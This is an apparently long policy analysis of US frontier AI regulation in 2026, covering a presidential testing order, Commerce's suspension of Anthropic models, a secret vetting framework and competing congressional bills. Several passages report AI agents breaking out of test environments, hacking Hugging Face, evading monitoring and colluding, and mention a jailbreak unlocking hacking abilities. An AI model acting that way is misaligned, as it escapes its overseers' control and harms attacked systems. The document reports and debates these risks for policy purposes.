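The tests cover only hacking. The order sets up no comparable review of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might resist its operators' control. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that it also leaves out models a company uses only internally, for example to do AI research. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because an agent could break out of a company's computers before it was released. Sanders thought the order might encourage companies to keep more models in-house.

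Sanders also pointed out that if the NSA keeps the threshold fixed, it will cover more and more models as the technology spreads, but if the agency raises it to follow the leading models, it will exclude older models that can still do damage. A classified process gives officials more freedom to adjust the threshold, but outsiders have to trust that they have good reasons. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri noted that the order has no procedure for a company to dispute whether its model is covered.

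The Congressional Research Service warned that if agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models and the flaws those models have found, hackers will have a good reason to attack the agencies.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that told the military and intelligence agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. It also told them to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the order, but it applies only to the government's own systems.

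### What outsiders asked for

Ball and the lawyer Kevin Frazier published *Kicking the Tires* on 5 May, after the New York Times had reported the White House's plans. The paper suggested that companies voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before its general release (Ball and Frazier, 2026). If CAISI found that the model could seriously threaten computer systems, CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree, because no company would want to explain after an attack why it had skipped the tests.

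As Frazier later said, the draft order's testing section was similar to this proposal. Both made testing voluntary and gave defenders time to repair their systems. But when the proposal came out, some officials were already arguing for early access to models without the power to block them, and CAISI already had voluntary agreements with the main companies. The order also omits two of the proposal's more distinctive features, testing led by CAISI and the use of CISA's fund. Ball knew the White House well and may have helped make the voluntary option respectable, but the texts alone are weak evidence that he and Frazier changed anything.

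Six days later, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to Trump with a much more detailed list of requests. Officials had told the companies about the plan, but Carson had to rely on press reports.

| Subject | What Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted | What Trump ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI | Models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
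| Dangers | Hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and possibly loss of control | Hacking |
| Who tests | CAISI as a technical adviser at least, with independent researchers also involved | The NSA decides, after consulting other officials |
| Enforcement | Federal contracts only for companies that pass, and compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | None |
| Publication | A public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for secrets | A classified process |
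| Conflicts of interest | Reviewers stand aside if their agency is in a dispute with the company | No such rule |

Carson got almost nothing that the administration hadn't already planned. His request on conflicts of interest deserved more attention. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court when Trump gave the NSA's director the power to classify Anthropic's models.

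The third appeal came from Trump's own supporters. In the week of the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies signed a letter urging him to test powerful models and approve them before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. Its signers had far more standing with Trump than a safety organisation did, but he cancelled even the voluntary order days later. The letter may have helped persuade him that he had to sign something in June, but nobody in the White House has said so publicly, and Bessent's camp had been pressing for the order all along.

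A poll released the day after the cancellation suggested that Bannon's group was not far from ordinary Republican opinion. In it, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, commissioned the poll, and people readily agree to block anything described as a threat to national security. Even allowing for that, only a minority of Trump's voters shared Sacks's position.

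Three phone calls therefore had more effect than a published proposal, a detailed letter and an appeal from 60 prominent allies. The callers had direct access to Trump and asked him to withhold his signature, which he could do immediately and alone. Carson was asking officials to write new rules, negotiate them between agencies and then enforce them.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign citizen, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The department used export control law, under which giving technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying.

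An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that might let anyone use Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon seems to have reported the jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore them on 1 July.

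Ball and Frazier had argued in May that the president probably couldn't force companies into a review. They had considered three laws, including the Defense Production Act that Biden used, but did not consider export controls. Commerce's directive did not technically require a review, but it showed that the government could remove a model from the market within hours, without a vote in Congress or a hearing.

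On 26 June, OpenAI introduced its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone but had limited it "at the request of the US government". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

### Does this amount to licensing?

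In law, a company needs a licence if it must get permission before acting and can be punished for going ahead without it. Trump's order doesn't require permission or set penalties for acting without it, but critics argue that the government's behaviour since April has amounted to a licensing requirement in practice.

According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, Anthropic turned down a government request to pause and lost its models for almost three weeks. OpenAI received a similar request two weeks later, complied, and waited for approval before releasing its model widely. The paper argues that a company in OpenAI's position could hardly treat the government's next request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached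 the same conclusion and added that "nobody knows what the requirements are".

In the spring, before the order, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but it did not examine OpenAI's plans for the similar GPT-5.5 as closely. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations could use Mythos, after several weeks of work with the government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

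The administration responds that the testing is voluntary and that Trump expressly ruled out licensing. On this view, the June restriction was a response to an emergency. Officials had learned of a specific weakness in one model, asked the company to wait, and lifted the restriction within weeks. OpenAI agreed to the request it received.

The clause against licensing is weaker than it sounds because it limits only what officials can do under one section of one order. Commerce acted under export control law, which the clause doesn't restrict. The emergency explanation fits Anthropic's case reasonably well, but it fits GPT-5.6 less well because the government intervened before the release and no one has publicly identified a particular flaw that justified the delay. Even two cases are enough for a company to plan its next launch around the government's approval.

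Sacks had warned that a voluntary review would become a licence, and in a sense he was right. But Commerce had the power to act against Anthropic even without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted the opposite in May, that without an order the government would control models through private deals and case-by-case demands. The government kept doing so after the order, at least until it finished the framework.

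Most of the critics object to how the government acted, not to the idea of it blocking a dangerous model. Transformer and Anthropic both argued that it should be able to do so, and the Center for American Progress accepted that the June action may have been legitimate. But officials had published no threshold for what makes a model too dangerous, and they acted after customers had started to rely on the models. Because of the feud with the Pentagon, nobody outside could tell whether Commerce was protecting the country or punishing a company that the administration disliked.

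A licensing law could address these problems by setting a standard in advance and giving companies a right to appeal. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting partly on these grounds. Companies would have a stricter duty than they do today, but they would know what it was.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August one of them said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it.

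The White House met with the leading companies on 4 August, and details appeared in the press the next morning. They included a plan to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare many small developers, usually at little risk because cheap models tend to be weaker. But price is a poor measure of danger, and by June the best open-weight model was only a few months behind closed ones at hacking.

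Developers of open models could have given useful comments on the exemption, but the White House largely left them out of the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from left and right that wanted the framework published. Large companies that have read the framework can plan their models and release dates around it, while smaller rivals have to guess what it requires. A public licensing law would at least let every company read the requirements.

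By early September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the critics included Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. The White House still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

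Trump's order included no step for public comment. He told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", and didn't mention universities, policy organisations or the public. The White House never published a draft of the order, so they couldn't comment on its text either.

Biden's Commerce Department had to ask for public comments on its 2024 reporting rule because the rule was meant to bind companies. Trump's officials avoided that requirement by making their framework voluntary. They could still have asked for comments, as NIST regularly does for voluntary guidance. The public was therefore not consulted on a testing system that can affect when a major model reaches the market, though it had been consulted on a mild reporting duty.

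### What secrecy does to expert scrutiny

There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If the NSA published its test questions, for example, developers could train their models on the answers. But Sanders pointed out that evaluators routinely publish their methods and results, including for tests of hacking, even when they keep the questions private.

Outside experts can't catch mistakes in the tests without knowing the methods. Suppose the tests ask a model to find flaws in a program's source code. Much hospital software is commercial, so an attacker would have only the finished program. A model could be poor at finding flaws in source code but good at finding them in finished programs, and it would then fall below the threshold despite being dangerous to hospitals. A specialist who read a description of the tests could quickly point this out. The NSA has able specialists,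 but they may share the assumptions behind the tests.

Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations had many faults, which researchers spent two years explaining publicly and with numbers. Nobody outside the government can analyze the NSA's threshold in the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that federally funded research centres would make good outside assessors, because centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already work for the Defense Department and don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank with early access to a model gains a commercial advantage, because it can repair its systems while its competitors wait. The Center for American Progress imagined a worse case, in which an administration gave one political party early access before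 an election and denied it to the other.

Publishing the criteria would not help an attacker much. Knowing that a trusted partner must, for instance, run critical infrastructure and meet a certain security standard would not show an attacker how to break into its systems.

Secrecy also makes it much harder to study influence. Anyone can compare Carson's letter with the June order and see that he lost on most points, but outsiders can't check whether the August framework uses wording that OpenAI or Anthropic suggested.

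### Trump's position in the autumn

In September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He met the leaders of the largest AI companies on 29 September and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

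In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. It is hard to derive a single policy from these statements. The closest thing to a common theme is China, which was also the reason he gave for calling off the signing in May. His administration's actions are a better guide to its policy than his remarks, and by then it had already held back the release of models made by the country's two leading AI companies.

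Choosing Clayton keeps frontier AI close to the intelligence agencies, which had been competing with Commerce over testing since the spring. Bessent, the official who took Mythos most seriously, has a seat on the force.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports Trump saying that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. This group is much wider than the companies that saw the framework in August, and the inclusion of religious organisations may reflect the same conservative unease as Bannon's letter. But officials choose whom to consult, unlike in a request for comment, which anyone can answer.

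## Congress and the frontier AI bills of 2024 to 2026

The White House could keep its testing framework secret because no statute required it to publish one. Between 2024 and 2026, members of Congress proposed public rules for frontier models, ranging from safety reports to a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work). None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Companies and policy organisations supplied many of the ideas, but the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the Democrats' victory in both chambers in November probably changed the bills more.

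### From misuse to loss of control

In April 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats as the extreme risks they wanted the government to guard against. All four involve people misusing a model, and the list did not include a model escaping its operators' control.

The House select committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025. The witnesses included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its AI and create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values.

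That September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put the idea into a bill, which defined a "loss-of-control scenario" to include an AI system that breaks its instructions, changes its own safety limits without permission or gets around attempts to shut it down. Malo Bourgon had used almost the same phrase in his statement to Schumer's forum in 2023. By 2025 the phrase was common among researchers, so the wording doesn't show who persuaded the two senators.

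After the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress could point to an actual event. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said on 23 July 2026 that a leading AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" (Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

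Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). In a letter on 13 October, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds told the White House that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. The letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Rounds had helped write Schumer's cautious roadmap two years earlier.

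Experts had therefore introduced some members to the idea of losing control of AI at least a year before the incident, and the incident gave members of both parties a reason to raise it in public. But these were eight of Congress's 535 members, and most of them were already working on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and Trump called them a hoax.

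### Private briefings

Some of the change probably came from unrecorded conversations. Schiff wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about an existential threat "for years". He had a reason to stress his own efforts, because he was criticising colleagues who he suspected had not done the same. Still, an official's own account is better evidence that such conversations took place than an advocate's.

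ControlAI, which in 2025 had asked the White House for a licensing system, has published figures for its briefings in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, who ran them, reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. By December 2025, more than 100 had publicly backed the group's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. ControlAI publishes the supporters' names, so anyone can check them, but the number of briefings is self-reported. Neither figure shows how many politicians changed their minds, since those who accept a briefing on AI risk may already be worried.

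Such claims are harder to check in Washington. Registered lobbyists must file quarterly reports on what they spent, which issues they raised and whether they contacted the House or the Senate. They don't have to name the members they met or describe what they said. If a group says it briefed 100 congressional offices, an outsider can confirm only that it was lobbying on AI at the time, unless the offices choose to say more.

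### From Romney's framework to a ban

Romney wrote his framework with fellow Republican Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. They sent it to Schumer's group a month before the roadmap came out. The framework would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology. Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. The senators left open whether a new agency or an existing one should issue the licences.

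Schumer's group did not adopt the licence proposed by the four sitting senators. Expert witnesses had also proposed the idea in 2023, without success. Romney and his colleagues turned their framework into a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

Later sponsors disagreed about which models to cover, what to require and which department to trust.

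| Proposal | What it covers | Main duty or power | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group, April 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations with broad or dangerous uses | A licence before release | A new or existing agency |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Taking part in federal tests before release | Energy Department |
| Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026 | The largest developers, judged partly by research spending | Safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports | Commerce Department |
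| Lieu and Moran, July 2026 | Powerful frontier models | A built-in "kill switch" and obedience to shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security |
| Thune and Klobuchar, version of 2024 | AI in high-stakes uses, such as critical infrastructure | Companies certify their own systems | Commerce Department |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | A ban, and a pause on advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

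Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework called for a licensing body, but their 2025 bill would only require developers to take part in a testing programme. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. A bad result would not by itself block a release, though the energy secretary would have to propose permanent rules within a year. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and long experience of secret weapons work, so it could probably start difficult tests sooner than a small office at Commerce. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

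Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted the government to be able to stop a model already in use. Their bill would let it shut down or restrict a risky model, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Stuart Russell had recommended a kill switch to the Senate three years earlier. But a shutdown order would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded, or an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

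The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar took the mildest approach. The Senate Commerce Committee approved their earlier bill in 2024. Thune said in September 2026 that they were still working on a new version, which they had not yet released.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, proposing a new Cabinet-level department and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). They also wanted to ban precursors because a government that waited for superintelligence to appear might be too late to stop it. But a broader list of precursors would extend the ban to more ordinary products, and Reason magazine argued in November that it would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better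 AI systems.

### Seven weeks of revision

The Obernolte-Trahan bill is the best case for studying outside influence because its sponsors published a draft, invited criticism and then published a new version. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had questioned Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. Obernolte said they wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before formally introducing it, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*.

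According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would require large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report serious safety incidents. It would also give the government's testing centre $100 million a year for three years, ten times its budget.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years, but could still regulate its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the rules that states could not enforce. A state could not, for example, make a developer test a model for hacking ability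 before release, but could still forbid an employer from using the model to reject job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording might override all three existing state laws on frontier developers.

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

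On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed the preemption, strengthened the audits and created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Representative Trahan's office. One supporter noted that the bill also gave the government emergency powers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) called seven weeks from draft to bill "fast for Congress on anything".

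The evidence that outside criticism changed this bill is fairly strong. The Institute for Law & AI asked for narrower preemption and stronger powers in June, and the July bill had both. Trahan's office attributed the narrower preemption to "stakeholder feedback", and Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, thanked researchers and civil society advocates for helping improve the bill. Many groups had objected to the preemption, so crediting any one of them is harder. Houchin also cited the Hugging Face incident, which may account for some of the added powers.

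One part of the bill, which would have private "independent verification organizations" check developers' safety measures, has a more identifiable source. Fathom, a nonprofit, had promoted a similar arrangement in California, and its chief executive praised the bill for relying on "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The idea is unusual enough to suggest that Fathom or its allies influenced the bill. A company that chooses and pays its own verifier may look for a lenient one, as companies have sometimes done with financial auditors, so the reliability of the checks would depend largely on how strictly the government supervised the verifiers.

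The reactions Trahan's office chose to publish were almost all favourable. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more critical in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which still objected to the preemption and pointed out that the bill gave employees no way to report violations.

### Where the text comes from

Members took much of the June draft from earlier legislation. It includes text from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that would give the testing centre a permanent legal basis. Its frontier rules also cover many of the same subjects as the state laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them in detail. A policy organisation can therefore influence Congress by helping to write a state law that federal staff later use as a model.

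OpenAI recommended this approach in its blueprint of 2 June. Under what the blueprint calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common elements of laws in California, New York and Illinois and then override those laws. The blueprint came out two days before the 269-page draft, so Obernolte and Trahan can't have based their text on the published version. OpenAI may have shared its ideas with them earlier, but the common source in state law is enough to explain the similarities.

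OpenAI also wanted the testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff. Under the proposal, the centre could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer could release the model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline, so some models could reach the market untested if the centre received more than it had time to test.

On 18 June, Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, published a markup of the blueprint that focused on whether it would work. She warned that Congress could abolish state rules in a day, while the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop, so developers might face neither in the meantime. She noted that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although its proposals on evaluation, liability and whistleblowers all depend on the term. Companies could remove trade secrets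 and security details from their public reports, so she recommended that they file a complete version confidentially with a regulator.

The FRONTIER Act did not fully solve the timing problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, still wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Khan's point was sound, but her markup had not changed this part of the bill by July.

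Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a tougher framework. It proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests or withdraw one already in use. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and some state laws would be overridden.

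Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported. A test for danger is much less useful if officials must then persuade a judge that catastrophe is imminent, and Anthropic's public framework had not prepared readers for that condition. The company may have thought a modest bill had a better chance of passing. The leak let other experts criticise the draft while Anthropic could still change it, which they could not have done if a member of Congress had introduced the text as their own.

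Americans for Responsible Innovation published its own proposal later that month. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). OpenAI had also asked for independent assessors to track recursive self-improvement, which it called potentially the most consequential safety issue of the decade.

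As Khan pointed out, there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so disclosure is a sensible first step. OpenAI's definition covers any AI development that AI speeds up, and the company saw early signs of this in existing systems. A ban using that definition would outlaw an engineer's coding assistant. A workable ban would have to draw a line somewhere between that assistant and a fully automated laboratory, and Congress would need to know what companies are doing to decide where.

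### Why the September warnings led to no vote

In the second week of September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products. By the weekend, the companies' chiefs seemed to agree that the government should regulate them, but they had not agreed on a bill. OpenAI backed talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

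Speaker Johnson, who controlled what reached the House floor, was content to let the companies police themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said on 15 September. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't, which gives its chief executive a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Johnson also warned that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. This is a serious objection to a ban like the one Sanders wanted, but a weak one to the FRONTIER Act, whose main requirements were reports and audits.

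Trump was openly hostile to AI regulation. He wrote the day before Johnson spoke that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. Others had suspected company chiefs of wanting rules to shut out rivals, but Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Senators had little reason to take a difficult vote on a bill he was likely to veto.

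The parties also disagreed about state laws. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard. Senate negotiators sought a compromise. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws but let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. It would also have given companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

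Members often blamed inaction on a lack of time. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the short time left and other priorities. Everett and Gold had already written in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. The only plausible measure was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

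The calendar is the least convincing of these explanations. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was nearly a year old and the FRONTIER Act had been available since July, so leaders could have held a vote if they wanted one. Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

The warnings led to more bills. Senator John Kennedy, who had asked the 2023 witnesses what reforms they proposed, prepared his own kill-switch bill, though senators didn't expect it to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Other senators proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then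 make law.

### The dispute over a new committee

After the November elections, AI became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, said on 19 November that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for harm and changes to the Senate's procedures so that powerful companies could not hold up a bill indefinitely.

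On the same day, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for a plan in a letter published by his office (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them". Gioino (2026) reported in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that he had compared frontier models with nuclear weapons and airplanes three days earlier. Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for such a committee in September. Lieu had privately suggested one for the House.

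Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers instead, along with stronger oversight by the existing committees. He also promised to advance legislation requiring independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to act quickly.

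A new committee could hire specialists and keep studying AI when other committees were busy with other subjects. Its usefulness would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor. Joint committees generally can't, and a select committee can do so only if its chamber allows it. Without that power, a new committee would have to wait for the regular committees to act, as the members of Schumer's 2023 group did. A committee that had the power would take work from Commerce, where Cantwell would normally become chair in January, and deciding which committee controls which bill could cause delay.

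Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, were more concerned about secrecy, and had objected to Schumer's off-the-record meetings in June 2023, before the forums began. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they called his choice "a consequential mistake" and wanted the next leader to work in public. Public hearings would let other experts correct a witness, though members may ask more basic questions off camera. The Senate could hold private technical briefings for staff and public hearings on the policy choices that follow.

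### The position before January 2027

Three stronger bills were under discussion by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them.

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
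| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Limits on how fast developers increase AI capabilities |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although preemption had been central to the June draft. Critics had asked for that change since June, but Trahan's bill had also lost its main Republican sponsor. She said she was still talking to Obernolte, who was not a formal sponsor of the new version. The elections had also given Democrats much less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican support.

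In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the "most promising" suggestions. His own bill relies on outside organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government staff inside the companies. That Act also goes much further on recursive self-improvement than requiring disclosure. The testing centre could limit the growth of a model's capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

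The White House was also moving towards outside checks. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The audits could help the case for a law if they reveal serious problems, but they could also give members of Congress who don't want one a reason to wait.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed expires with it. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they will face much the same shortage of votes. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would leave them at least four votes short of ending debate on most bills and 11 short of overriding a veto. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because Maloy, a Utah Republican, backs it. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, companies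 would have to comply from January 2029, the month his term ends.
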